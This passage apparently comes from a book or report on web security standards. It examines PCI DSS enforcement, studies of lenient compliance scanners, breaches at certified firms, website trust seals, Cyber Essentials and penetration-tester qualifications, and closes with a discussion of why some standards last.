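Web security testing guides are optional, but a company must agree to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) to take card payments. The standard covers everyone who stores, processes or transmits card data, from large banks to one-person online shops. Few laws require it. The card networks impose it through contracts, and they can do this because few shops can do without cards.

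### One rulebook for all the networks

Visa, Mastercard and other card networks began setting up security programmes for merchants in 1999 and 2000, according to Verizon's *The history of PCI compliance*. Each wrote its own rules. TaoSecurity's *Payment Card Industry Security Guidelines* (2005) lists four sets that companies had to deal with at once, from Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover.

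Visa and Mastercard then combined their programmes into one standard, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)?* (2012) explains. It took effect in December 2004, and the other main networks endorsed it. John Shaughnessy, a Visa executive, said in Hospitality Technology's *Credit Report* that a merchant could prove its compliance once and every network would accept the result. Like CVE, the shared standard spared people duplicate work. But MITRE had to persuade security vendors to adopt CVE names, while the card networks could cut off a merchant that refused to comply.

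The standard has 12 main requirements, which include installing firewalls, encrypting card data sent over public networks and testing security regularly. By 2009 they had grown to more than 225 detailed requirements. Five card networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council in September 2006 to own and update the standard, but the council does not enforce it. Visa's *Security Standards* notes that Visa still runs its own enforcement, and the other networks do the same.

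### Contracts, fines and paid assessors

A card payment usually involves two banks, the one that issued the customer's card and the *acquiring bank*, which collects the money for the merchant. Merchants deal mainly with their acquiring bank rather than with Visa or Mastercard, so the networks make acquiring banks responsible for their merchants' compliance. The banks then write the standard into the merchants' contracts. If a merchant fails to comply, the network can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant. After a breach, the merchant may also have to cover fraudulent purchases and some of the issuing banks' losses.

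The heaviest penalty is exclusion from the card networks. In June 2005 it emerged that thieves had taken data on 40 million cards from CardSystems Solutions, which processed payments for merchants. The company had kept unencrypted data that its contracts required it to delete. Visa and American Express stopped working with it, and another company bought it that December.

Michael Jones, the technology chief of the craft chain Michaels, told a congressional hearing on the standard in March 2009 that a retailer like Michaels could not survive without accepting Visa (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2010). Visa had also encouraged compliance with $20 million in incentive payments, and from October 2007 it let acquiring banks qualify for lower fees if their merchants complied. According to Visa, about 90% of large American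 merchants had formally shown that they complied by the time of the hearing.

How a merchant shows compliance depends on its size. Merchants with more than six million card payments a year need an on-site audit by a *qualified security assessor*. Those with fewer than a million usually fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pay an *approved scanning vendor* to scan their systems from outside every three months. The acquiring bank may ask less of the smallest merchants. These smallest merchants accounted for over 80% of card data thefts between 2005 and 2007 but handled only 32% of transactions.

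The council accredits both scanning vendors, which pay a fee and have to pass a trial on a test site, and assessors, who take a course and an examination every year. But the merchant chooses and pays the firm, so the firm has an incentive to be lenient, as it does under the Common Criteria. The questionnaires depend on merchants answering honestly. The most detailed one for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of them, according to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*.

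At the 2009 hearing, retailers complained about the cost, which the subcommittee's chair, Yvette Clarke, put at up to $18 million a year for the largest merchants. They also argued that the networks were making shops protect a badly designed system. Jones had spent three years asking to send encrypted card numbers to the bank, but the bank accepted only unencrypted ones. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation wanted merchants to be able to keep just an authorisation code for each sale, which would be useless to a thief. Visa's representative, Joseph Majka, replied that Visa did not require merchants to keep card numbers. Jones answered that banks identified disputed payments by card number, so a shop that didn't keep the numbers would lose every dispute.

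The retailers wanted the card companies to bear more of the cost, but there was some evidence that redesigning the cards could work. Clarke cited British figures showing that losses on transactions fell by 67% between 2004 and 2007, after banks introduced cards with a chip and a PIN. Some of the fraud moved to countries that still relied on magnetic stripes, and a chip does not protect a card number that a customer types into a website. But a safer card helps every shop that accepts it, including those whose owners know nothing about security.

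### Code reviews and firewalls

Requirement 6.5 obliged developers to avoid a set of common coding flaws taken from the OWASP Top 10. OWASP had written the Top 10 to raise awareness, but it was now part of the contracts of merchants who might never have heard of OWASP.

Requirement 6.6, which dealt with websites already in use, became binding on June 30, 2008 (CGISecurity, *Today's the day! PCI DSS section 6.6 is required*). From then on, a company that took card payments online had to have its website's code reviewed or put a web application firewall in front of the site.

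A reviewer who found SQL injection would tell the programmer to replace the query, while a firewall would block anything that looked like an SQL command but leave the faulty query in place. The firewall is useful when a shop can't change the software quickly, or at all. It is much less useful against a flaw like WackoPicko's reusable coupon, because each request that exploits it looks normal.

The rule gave reviewers and firewall makers many customers who had to meet a deadline. A firewall probably appealed to companies that would rather buy a product than pay for a review and the repairs it recommended. In October 2008 the PCI Security Standards Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* noted that vendors sold these firewalls under several names, including "application gateways" and "secure proxies". It warned buyers to find out what a product could inspect.

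The council also explained what would count:

- **Reviews:** Nobody had to read the code. A manual test of the running site was enough, and so was an automated scan by someone who knew how to set up the tool and interpret the results. A company could use its own staff, but not the team that had written the application.
- **Firewalls:** The product had to respond to at least the threats in the OWASP Top 10 or Requirement 6.5, and to inspect what the site sent out as well as what came in. Installing it was not enough, because somebody also had to configure and monitor it.

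The council would have preferred companies to both review their code and install a firewall, but accepted that many could not afford to. The clarification made it harder to claim compliance by installing any product sold as a firewall. It also confirmed that a scan could replace a code review, which was lenient because scanners miss many vulnerabilities.

Version 4 of the standard ended the choice by requiring public web applications to have an automated tool that continually detects and blocks attacks, usually a web application firewall. This requirement took effect on March 31, 2025. Companies must still find and fix flaws in their code under other requirements.

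Two more rules took effect on the same day, both about scripts, the small programs that a web page runs in the customer's browser. Payment pages often load scripts from other companies, for example to measure advertising. An attacker who tampers with one can copy card numbers as customers type them, even if the shop never stores them. Under Requirement 6.4.3, companies must list every script on their payment pages, justify each one and check that nobody has altered it. Under Requirement 11.6.1, they must check for unauthorised changes to the page as it reaches the browser, normally at least once a week.

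The council and a retail and hospitality security group had warned about these attacks, and how hard they were to detect, in an August 2019 bulletin (PCI Security Standards Council and RH-ISAC's *The Threat of Online Skimming to Payment Security* (2019)). The new rules became binding more than five and a half years later. They also created another market. SecurityMetrics' *A Buyer's Guide to Code Free PCI Requirement 6.4.3 and 11.6.1 Solutions* compares five vendors, including SecurityMetrics itself.

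### Scanning a deliberately flawed shop

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, presented in 2019, Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao tested how much a passed scan shows about a site's security. They built an online shop called BuggyCart from software that real merchants use and planted 35 flaws in it. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of these from outside. The other six were problems such as storing the card's security code, which nobody can see without access to the database. Under the council's rules, a merchant had to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws before passing.

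The researchers then behaved like a merchant who wanted a certificate for as little work as possible:

1. They ordered a scan of the shop with all 35 flaws in place.
2. They fixed only what the scanner's report said they had to fix.
3. They ordered another scan, and continued until the shop passed.

They did this with six scanning services, four of them from approved vendors. All six certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

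| Scanner | Approved by the council | List price | Flaws found in the first scan, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed, of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because the cheaper service ran on the more expensive one's system.

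The remaining flaws included the SQL injection and cross-site scripting flaws, which none of the six scanners had found, although the council had said in 2008 that thieves often got in through SQL injection. The scanners had probably tested for these flaws, since each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Scanner 2, the best of the group, reported SQL injection in a harmless feature for switching currencies. The researchers had to rewrite working code to clear this false report, while the two real SQL injection flaws stayed in the login pages.

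Other flaws remained because the scanners passed the shop despite finding them. All six detected that the shop's database was open to connections from the internet. Under the council's guide for scanning vendors, a shop should fail for this, but only scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. Merchants have difficulty learning which vendors are strict because some forbid customers from publishing test results. The researchers left out all the names for that reason.

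In the second part of the study, the researchers checked 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They couldn't attack other people's shops, so they wrote a tool that ran 17 non-intrusive tests and did not look for SQL injection or cross-site scripting. It found that 86% of the sites had at least one violation that should have made them fail, and 43% had two or more. The share with at least one such violation was 82% among the most popular sites and 95% among the least popular.

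The most common violation behind the 86% figure, found on 63% of the sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking that they were unaltered. This is risky, but the standard had no explicit rule about it until version 4. Clearer problems were less common, with 14% of the sites not switching visitors to an encrypted connection and 5% leaving a database open to the internet. The researchers also assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because the sites' banks should have required one, but they could not confirm this. The sites might have used weak scanners, or their banks might not have read the reports.

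The BuggyCart results are more direct evidence about certification, though they cover only four of the 97 vendors approved at the time and none of the on-site audits that large merchants need.

The researchers sent their paper to the council in May 2019, and the council passed it to the companies that run its test sites for scanning vendors. The council said it regularly changed the tests to stop vendors from gaming them, and that it warned vendors or removed them from its list after feedback from customers. Customer feedback is a weak check on lenient scanners, since a merchant who passes easily has little reason to complain. A few shops fixed their own problems, including Netflix, which had updated some vulnerable software before the paper came out, but none of this shows that the scanners got better.

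### Breaches at certified companies

On February 27, 2008, the American supermarket chain Hannaford learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network, and it received its PCI certificate the next day. Thieves had installed malicious software on servers for every Hannaford store, and the software copied card data as customers paid. Clarke's subcommittee obtained documents showing both dates and made them public at the 2009 hearing.

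Heartland Payment Systems, which processed payments for other businesses, had also passed its assessment before thieves took more than 100 million card numbers in 2008. The retailer Target passed in September 2013 and by December had lost data on 40 million cards.

Critics concluded that a certificate describes a company on a single day. It also covers only the systems within the assessment's scope, and assessors often check only a sample of those. Majka told the House Committee on Homeland Security that thieves commonly got in through systems unrelated to payments but connected to payment systems, such as a company's public website, which they attacked with SQL injection. Visa treats a poorly protected connection like this as a failure to comply, but an assessor can miss it by setting the scope too narrowly.

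Bob Russo, who ran the council, replied that it had "never found a breached entity to have been in full compliance" at the time of the breach. Visa made the same argument. Russo compared an assessment to one frame of a film, because a company could pass and then fall out of compliance almost immediately, for example by delaying a software update.

This is a reasonable account of a company that becomes careless after passing, but it doesn't explain Hannaford, where the theft was already under way when the company was certified. Either the assessor certified a company that did not comply, or a company can comply while thieves are copying its customers' cards. If Russo is right that compliance can lapse within a day, a bank can't tell from a months-old certificate whether the merchant complies now.

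### Testing the council's claim

In principle, one breached company that met every requirement would refute Russo's claim. But an investigator who already knows how the thieves got in, and has more than 225 detailed requirements to choose from, will nearly always find one the company broke. Some requirements, such as the duty to "develop and maintain secure systems", are so broad that a successful break-in almost proves a violation. Others, such as the ban on storing a card's security code, are specific enough to check fairly.

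The claim would be more convincing if the networks published which rules each company had broken and whether those failures had let the thieves in. When Clarke asked Visa exactly how Heartland had failed to comply, Visa cited a confidentiality agreement and suggested asking Heartland.

It would also help to know how many companies break the rules without suffering a breach. According to The SSL Store, Verizon examined 334 compliance reports and found that less than 28% of organisations complied fully in 2019. If that rate is typical and the standard gave no protection, about 72% of breached companies would still be non-compliant. The chance that ten breached companies in a row were all non-compliant would then be only about 4% (0.72^10), so a long run of them would be evidence that the standard works if investigators judged all companies equally strictly. But investigators almost certainly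 judge breached companies more strictly, because they search those companies' systems for the cause of a known theft. A fair test would have the same people inspect breached and unbreached companies without knowing which were which.

The council and Visa had no such comparison in 2009. They cited an earlier Verizon report, which found that 95% of breached organisations were not effectively monitoring access to their networks. This specific failure would clearly help a thief, but there is no matching figure for companies that escaped a breach, and many of them may have monitored their networks just as badly.

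The council also did not collect statistics on breaches. When asked how the council knew that the standard worked, Russo said that the evidence had to be indirect and cited historically low rates of card fraud. But the networks were also using software to block suspicious payments, which could explain the low rates on its own. Majka pointed out that nobody knew how many breaches the standard had prevented. Jones, who was mostly critical of the programme, thought that card data had become safer since it began, but probably would have done so without it.

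The strongest case is for the ban on keeping sensitive card data after a payment. Majka said that thieves used to find three, four or five years' worth of records on a merchant's servers and no longer did. Visa gave no figures and had an interest in claiming this improvement. But the explanation is simple, since even intruders who get into a merchant's servers can't steal records that have been deleted.

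## Website security seals and qualifications for testers

An online shop has to follow the payment industry's standard, but its customers rarely see any sign of this. In the late 1990s, companies began selling seals that shops could display on their web pages to show that an outside firm had checked the site. No rule required a seal, but shops bought them to reassure customers. Seal companies attracted new clients with stories from existing ones about higher sales.

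### Adverse selection

A seal is useful to a shopper only if good sites are more likely to have one than bad sites. A famous retailer gains little from a seal because people already trust it, while an unknown site with something to hide may gain a lot. If the check is easy to pass, the sites that buy the seal may be worse than average. Economists call this *adverse selection*, and insurers face it when bad drivers buy more cover than good ones.

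Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this effect among sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known seal company, whose seal covered privacy rather than resistance to attack. Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings of about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in every form it found, to measure how much junk mail followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

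| | Sites rated | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, so a shopper who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less if it had the seal.

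Certified sites may have failed SiteAdvisor's tests more often because they were more complex and so had more ways to fail. When Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the link between certification and failure was weaker but still statistically significant. SiteAdvisor also measured things TRUSTe had never promised. A test address given to one certified site, Maxmoolah, received 485 emails in a week, and TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send. That is a fair defence of TRUSTe's reviewers, but it doesn't help shoppers who took the seal as a sign of an honest business.

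TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an early version of the study and said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. This suggests that the review involved some work, but not that certified sites were better than the rest.

The problem seems to have grown over time. None of the 28 sites TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 by January 2006. The trend is only approximate because Edelman had to judge former members by their later behaviour. A likely explanation is that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and more dubious sites could then benefit from it by buying the seal.

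BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better in the ratings, though with only three untrustworthy sites the difference could be due to chance. The checks were slow, few sites applied, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

### Seals that disappear

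Other companies sold seals specifically for security. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) studied ten providers, which charged $84 to $2,388 a year and usually scanned their clients' sites daily or weekly. It found 8,302 sites with these seals, more than a third of them shops.

They matched 2,238 of the sites with sites of the same type and similar popularity that had no seal, and checked both groups for nine outward signs of good or bad security. Only three signs differed significantly, and two of those favoured the sites without seals. For example, 11.9% of the sites without seals used tokens that protect forms against CSRF attacks, compared with 6.4% of the sites with seals. On these signs, the sites with seals were therefore about as well secured as similar sites without them.

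The researchers also asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to try to break in, and nine agreed. They spent no more than eight hours on each and found severe flaws in seven. In three of the four shops, they could order goods or services at a price of their choosing. When the researchers asked one certified shop for permission, the apostrophe in the word "don't" in their message caused a database error, a classic sign of SQL injection. The flaws were not hard to find, but nine volunteers are too few to estimate a rate for all certified sites.

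The researchers also built a shop with 12 vulnerabilities and had eight of the providers scan it. The best found five, and two found none because they used tools not designed for web applications. The later BuggyCart study of card-industry scans had similar results. A dishonest owner could also fool all eight seal providers by adding two lines to the server's settings that sent their scanners to a harmless page.

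A seal could even help an attacker. If a scan found a flaw and the owner did not fix it within a few days, most providers replaced the seal with an invisible image. Shoppers noticed nothing, since most pages have no seal anyway. But the page still requested the image from the provider, so a program could tell that the seal had gone. An attacker could use this as follows:

1. Make a list of sites with seals and check each image daily.
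2. When a seal disappears, assume that the site probably has a flaw its owner has not fixed.
3. Get a seal or a free trial from the same provider for another site, and record the requests that the provider's scanner sends.
4. Send the same requests to the first site to find out what the flaw is.

The researchers tried the monitoring step for two months. Seals disappeared or reappeared on 333 sites and stayed invisible on another 189. An invisible seal could mean that the site was vulnerable or that its owner had stopped paying. Three providers revealed enough other information to rule out nonpayment, and the researchers concluded that about 100 of these providers' client sites were most likely vulnerable.

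When a scan found vulnerabilities, the provider could hide the seal, which alerted attackers, or leave it up, which misled shoppers. Norton, whose seal was the most common of the ten, left it up.

ControlScan, an American seal company, gave failing sites a different seal. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, sued it. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010), a site that failed ControlScan's scan because of a possible severe vulnerability could display a "Registered Member" seal indefinitely. Shoppers who clicked on it read that the site was "currently working towards meeting" the card industry's standard, but ControlScan did not check whether the owner was fixing anything. It also gave a "Privacy Reviewed" seal to sites that failed its privacy check because they had no privacy policy. Every seal showed the current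 date, although ControlScan scanned some sites only once a week and never reviewed others again.

ControlScan settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC (2010) required it to tell its clients to take the seals down. The founder gave up $102,000. The company could not pay its $750,000 judgment, so the FTC suspended it.

### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate covers five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blog post by Anne W, reports that a forerunner of the NCSC investigated attacks on several large organisations before the certificate existed. It concluded that one or more of these controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. None of the five controls deals with the code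 that a company writes for its own website.

The scheme opened in June 2014. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, has its board sign off the answers and sends them to an assessor. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. Certification is officially voluntary, but many suppliers need it because the government requires it for some of its contracts.

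Organisations received 46,245 basic Cyber Essentials certificates and 15,185 Plus certificates in the year to June 2026, a record, but Britain has about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) adds that nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates were renewals.

There is good evidence that the controls work. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, cites a 2015 study in which the controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully dealt with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly dealt with another 29%. But firms can adopt the controls without a certificate, and may fill in a questionnaire without having adopted them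 properly.

To find out what the certificate adds, the evaluators surveyed 606 current or former holders and 516 organisations that had never had one. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But they also said they would probably have adopted the controls without the certificate, rating the likelihood between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10 on average for each of the five controls. The organisations without certificates were about as confident in their own security, which the evaluators thought was probably overconfidence. If they are right, the holders' confidence is also weak evidence that the controls improved their protection.

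The evaluators did not try to count successful attacks, which are infrequent and often go unreported. They adjusted the comparison group for size and region but could not check how else the two groups differed. They said complete causality was "extremely difficult" to establish.

Smaller organisations that get certified can opt in to a free insurance policy. In 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. The NCSC now puts the difference at 92%, based on data from the insurer.

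Careful firms are probably more likely to apply, which would explain some of this gap even if the certificate did nothing. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because many firms did not apply simply out of concern for security. The most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35% of holders, was that a government contract required it. The comparison may also be biased because certified firms get the policy free, while uncertified firms presumably have to buy it. Firms that expect trouble are more likely to buy insurance, so the uncertified firms with policies may be riskier than average, which would make the certificate look better than it is. Neither DSIT's evaluation nor Anne W gives the number of firms or claims behind the percentages.

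One of Britain's largest wealth managers asked more than 2,800 independent partner firms to get the Plus certificate, and security incidents fell by about 80%, according to the NCSC. Because the request came from the company, this comparison largely avoids the problem of careful firms volunteering. But the company may have introduced other protections at the same time, and there was no uncertified group of partners for comparison.

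In November 2026 the government began paying 75% of the basic fee for small and medium-sized businesses, reducing their cost to between £80 and £125 plus tax. Some suppliers to large companies pay nothing, according to the digital ministry's press release *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (DCMS, 2026). If the government offered some of the free places by lottery, it could measure how much difference certification makes by comparing later insurance claims from firms that won places with those from firms that didn't.

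### Exams for penetration testers

Clients who can't judge a penetration test for themselves often look at the tester's qualifications instead.

| | What it examines | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| CHECK | Testing companies, and the skills and security clearance of their staff | British government departments and other public bodies |
| CREST | Companies' procedures and, separately, testers' skills | Private clients, financial regulators and the CHECK scheme |
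| OSCP | One person's ability to break into a set of computers | Employers |

The NCSC runs CHECK, which approves companies to test government systems. Testers can qualify through exams set by outside bodies such as CREST, a non-profit founded in Britain in 2006. CREST admits testing companies as members after reviewing how they work and handle clients' data. It also examines individual testers at several levels, with separate advanced certificates for networks and web applications. The higher exams include practical attacks on computers that CREST has set up.

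The OSCP, from the American training company OffSec, is almost entirely practical. Candidates have just under 24 hours to break into a group of unfamiliar computers while a supervisor watches by webcam, then another 24 hours to write a report. This is much harder to pass by memorising facts than a multiple-choice test. But candidates know that the exam machines can be broken into. On a real job there may be no way in, so the tester has to decide when to stop looking, and a lazy tester can save the most time by stopping too early.

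Practical exams also depend on candidates not knowing the answers in advance. In August 2020 someone posted files on GitHub that included internal training documents from NCC Group, one of Britain's largest testing companies, and detailed notes on CREST's exams. Critics called the notes cheat sheets. NCC Group acknowledged that some of the training material was its own. CREST commissioned an independent investigation and updated its exams, and NCC Group remained a CREST member.

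The leak did not show how many candidates had used the notes. But anyone who had used them would have the same certificate as a candidate who had worked out the attacks alone, so a client could not tell them apart. Large testing companies had the most candidates and the most former candidates who could pass on what they remembered.

### Who pays and who checks

Whoever wants a security seal or a tester qualification usually pays the issuer, as with the card industry's assessors. A seal company that fails a shop may lose the next year's fee, while an exam body that fails a candidate often gets a second fee when the candidate tries again. An exam body therefore risks less income by being strict, although CREST also depends on member companies that want their staff to pass.

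| | How a holder can lose it | Who oversees the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Website seals | By failing a scan, with most security seals; TRUSTe revoked two certificates in its first ten years | Nobody routinely, though the FTC can sue over false claims |
| Cyber Essentials | By not passing again each year | The NCSC, through a company called IASME that accredits the assessors' firms |
| CHECK | The NCSC can withdraw a company's approval | The government, which is also a main customer |
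| CREST | Testers' certificates expire after three years, and CREST can expel a company | Its member companies; the NCSC decides whether its exams count for CHECK |
| OSCP | The original certificate does not expire; a newer version, OSCP+, lasts three years | OffSec itself |

CHECK has the most direct oversight, because a government that approves bad testers puts its own systems at risk. Seal companies had little to lose from a bad decision. TRUSTe told the public in its terms not to rely on its certifications. According to Edelman, its reviews of 3,416 complaints received from January 2003 onwards led to no changes at certified sites.

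The FTC had endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to broad privacy regulation. It later accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. The FTC (2015) finalized a settlement that required TRUSTe to pay $200,000 and stop misrepresenting how it certified sites. Edelman had suggested publishing the complaints that seal companies received and making the companies liable for negligent certification. Either measure would have given them a reason to investigate bad sites before a regulator got involved.

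## Why some web security standards lasted

The TRUSTe seal and CVE numbers appeared within a few years of each other, and both were voluntary. Rival security companies came to depend on CVE, while the seal became a poor guide to which sites to trust. A standard can last for decades without making anyone safer, so the table lists survival and effectiveness separately.

| | Orange Book and Common Criteria | CVE | OWASP Top 10 | Testing guides | Card industry standard | Seals and qualifications |
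|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate problem | Buyers could not judge a product's security | Products had different names for one flaw | Developers overlooked common mistakes | Clients did not know what testers did | Each card network had its own rules | Customers could not judge a site or a tester |
| Cost of adoption | Often years of evaluation | About one extra database column | Very little | Testers' time | Up to $18 million a year for the largest merchants | From under $100 a year for a seal to months of study for an exam |
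| Gatekeeper | Government buyers, who often made exceptions | None at first, later US agencies | None at first, later the card industry and other buyers | Rarely any | Card networks and banks | None for seals; some government buyers for Cyber Essentials and CHECK |
| Who pays for upkeep | Governments, and vendors through laboratory fees | The US government | Volunteers and sponsors | Mostly volunteers | The card networks' council, partly from vendors' fees | Mostly the holders |
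| How it learns from incidents | Slowly, through rulings and new profiles | Newly reported flaws become entries | Test data and a survey every three or four years | Volunteers revise the tests | New versions, sometimes years after a warning | Poorly for seals; CREST updated its exams after a leak |
| Did it last? | Orange Book no; Common Criteria mainly for smart cards and similar hardware | Yes | Yes | OWASP's guide yes, ISSAF no | Yes | Exams and Cyber Essentials yes, some seals no |
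| Evidence of better security | Participants' opinions | Almost none | CSRF declined, but the cause is unclear | Tests find flaws; the effect on break-ins is unknown | Weak, except for the ban on keeping sensitive data | Fewer insurance claims with Cyber Essentials; none for seals |

*A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010) reviews sociologists' research on standards in fields from railways to medicine and concludes that "many if not most standards never catch on". It distinguishes four kinds of standards, which fix terms, product features, procedures or results. CVE fixes terms, the ASVS mostly fixes features, and a testing guide fixes procedures. A standard for results might require a hospital to keep complications after an operation below a certain rate. None of the six cases sets a limit like this on break-ins, so the people running these standards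 never had to count them, which is one reason the bottom row contains so little evidence.

### Compulsion

The card networks spread their standard by threatening to cut off companies that ignored it. The Defense Department made the Orange Book a standard in 1985, but official backing did much less to spread it. The department had much more to lose by turning companies away. Visa loses little when it drops one merchant, because customers can use their cards at another shop. When the Air Force tried to insist on a B2 system, only one product qualified.

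The US government had similar trouble with its other computing standards. A 1965 law required the agency now called NIST to write uniform standards for federal computers. According to Choi's *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, the agency published only 27 in the first ten years. Each took about three years to write, or five if an industry group was involved. NIST has since withdrawn nearly all of its federal computing standards, though the one for encryption equipment, FIPS 140, survives. Its recent security frameworks are voluntary and avoid fixed targets. Choi thinks NIST moved away from uniform standards because software developers work in too many different ways for one standard to suit them all.

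Dozens of products used CVE names before any government agency required them. The OWASP Top 10 was also well known before most of the contracts that mention it were written. In both cases, the agencies and contracts expanded the use of a standard that people had already adopted.

Companies sometimes ask for compulsory rules. In an interview for Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025), Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that around 2018 telecoms companies told the government it was "just asking us nicely to do expensive things" and that they wanted a law. Their boards would pay for security if competitors had to pay too. Industry bodies can enforce rules too. RAND, an American research institute, examined seven security regimes in US industries such as nuclear power and health care, and found industry consortia as well as federal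 agencies overseeing them.

### Usefulness to rivals

CVE helped competing vendors at the same time because it let customers match one product's results with another's. The payment card standard replaced several sets of rules, and the Common Criteria spared vendors a second evaluation abroad.

Some standards were useful to competing companies and still failed. Companies copied the Open Source Vulnerability Database in bulk without paying for it, and it closed. The Application Vulnerability Description Language would have let scanners and firewalls from different companies work together, but each company had to write new software first.

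Other standards last because they distinguish rivals from one another. A penetration tester takes the OSCP exam to stand out from testers who haven't passed it, and the certificate would be worth less if every tester had one. Usefulness to rivals is therefore a good explanation for why shared names lasted, but a poor one for why qualifications did.

It also helps if only a few organisations have to agree. Timmermans and Epstein note that the electrical industry had relatively few companies and standardised quickly, while the fragmented chemical industry had to wait for mergers. CVE and the card standard also began with small groups. Nobody could have negotiated with millions of website owners. Standards reached them mainly through the far fewer companies that supplied their software or processed their payments.

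### Modest scope

Size alone doesn't explain which standards lasted. The Orange Book, which graded whole operating systems, and ISSAF, which ran to more than a thousand pages, did not last, while a list of names and a list of ten risks did. But the payment card standard has lasted with hundreds of detailed requirements, and the Web Application Security Consortium's classification lapsed even though it began with only 24 kinds of attack. Many of NIST's withdrawn standards were modest too. The early ones covered things like magnetic tape, punch cards and codes for counties, and a punch card standard has little use after people stop using punch cards.

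The closest thing to a controlled comparison is MITRE's attempt to repeat CVE's success with a list of suspicious network events. The list came from the same organisation and had a similarly simple format, but vendors had no common idea of what counted as one event, and it never became established. A standard's success seems to depend on how much people have to agree on, and even a short document can require a lot of agreement.

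How strictly people must follow a standard depends on what it is for. Timmermans and Epstein report that loose standards, which users can adapt, may work better than rigid ones. But looseness can ruin a standard. In the 1980s the operating system UNIX seemed the obvious common standard, but designers produced so many versions that it no longer made different computers compatible. A tester can rewrite an entry in OWASP's testing guide to suit a client and lose little, but CVE numbers are useful only if vendors don't change them.

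### Free access and steady maintainers

Anyone can read the OWASP Top 10 or use CVE numbers for free. However, buying the document is often a small part of the work and expense of meeting a standard. The Orange Book's evaluators charged nothing, but vendors still spent years on the process. ISO, the international standards body, sells its standards, and firms will pay to read them when customers ask for a certificate. By 2006, more than 775,000 firms had certificates for ISO 9000, its quality management standard.

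Upkeep is a better explanation, though standards whose content goes out of date quickly need more of it. CVE would lose much of its value within weeks if nobody added newly found flaws to it, whereas NIST's guide to security testing has survived without updates. Maintainers can be volunteers, as at OWASP, but somebody has to replace those who leave. The vulnerability database and the consortium's classification were both free, and both ran out of people to maintain them.

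Low cost and dependable upkeep together explain the survival of the voluntary standards better than either does alone. They don't explain the survival of the card standard, which was expensive and unpopular with retailers but had gatekeepers who could enforce it. The Orange Book was also expensive, but its gatekeepers kept making exceptions.

### Early leads and forgotten failures

CVE may have lasted partly because it came first. Timmermans and Epstein use the clumsy QWERTY keyboard to show that a standard need not be the best option. Once scanners, databases and contracts all use CVE numbers, a better list can replace CVE only if their owners switch together. The Open Source Vulnerability Database was broader than CVE, but it opened to the public almost five years later.

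An early lead is a strong rival explanation for why CVE lasted, but a weak one for testing guides. A vendor that switches to a different set of vulnerability names can no longer match its findings with everyone else's, while a tester can change guides without asking anyone. The Orange Book did not last despite its early start, and Herzog's testing manual did not become dominant even though it appeared about three years before OWASP began its guide.

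An early lead can also preserve mistakes. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, an overview of eight fields, reports the cybersecurity lawyer Stewart Baker's point that early design choices carry the "DNA" of their historical moment and are hard to undo. CVE still suffers from its designers' decision to leave out affected products.

Survivorship bias is harder to deal with. People write about standards that lasted and failures big enough to be embarrassing, but a small proposal that nobody adopted may leave no trace. If hundreds of cheap, well-maintained lists have vanished, low cost and good upkeep explain much less about why other standards lasted than they seem to. The recorded failures are only a partial check, because it is easy to find a reason for a failure after the fact.

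### Have common web flaws declined?

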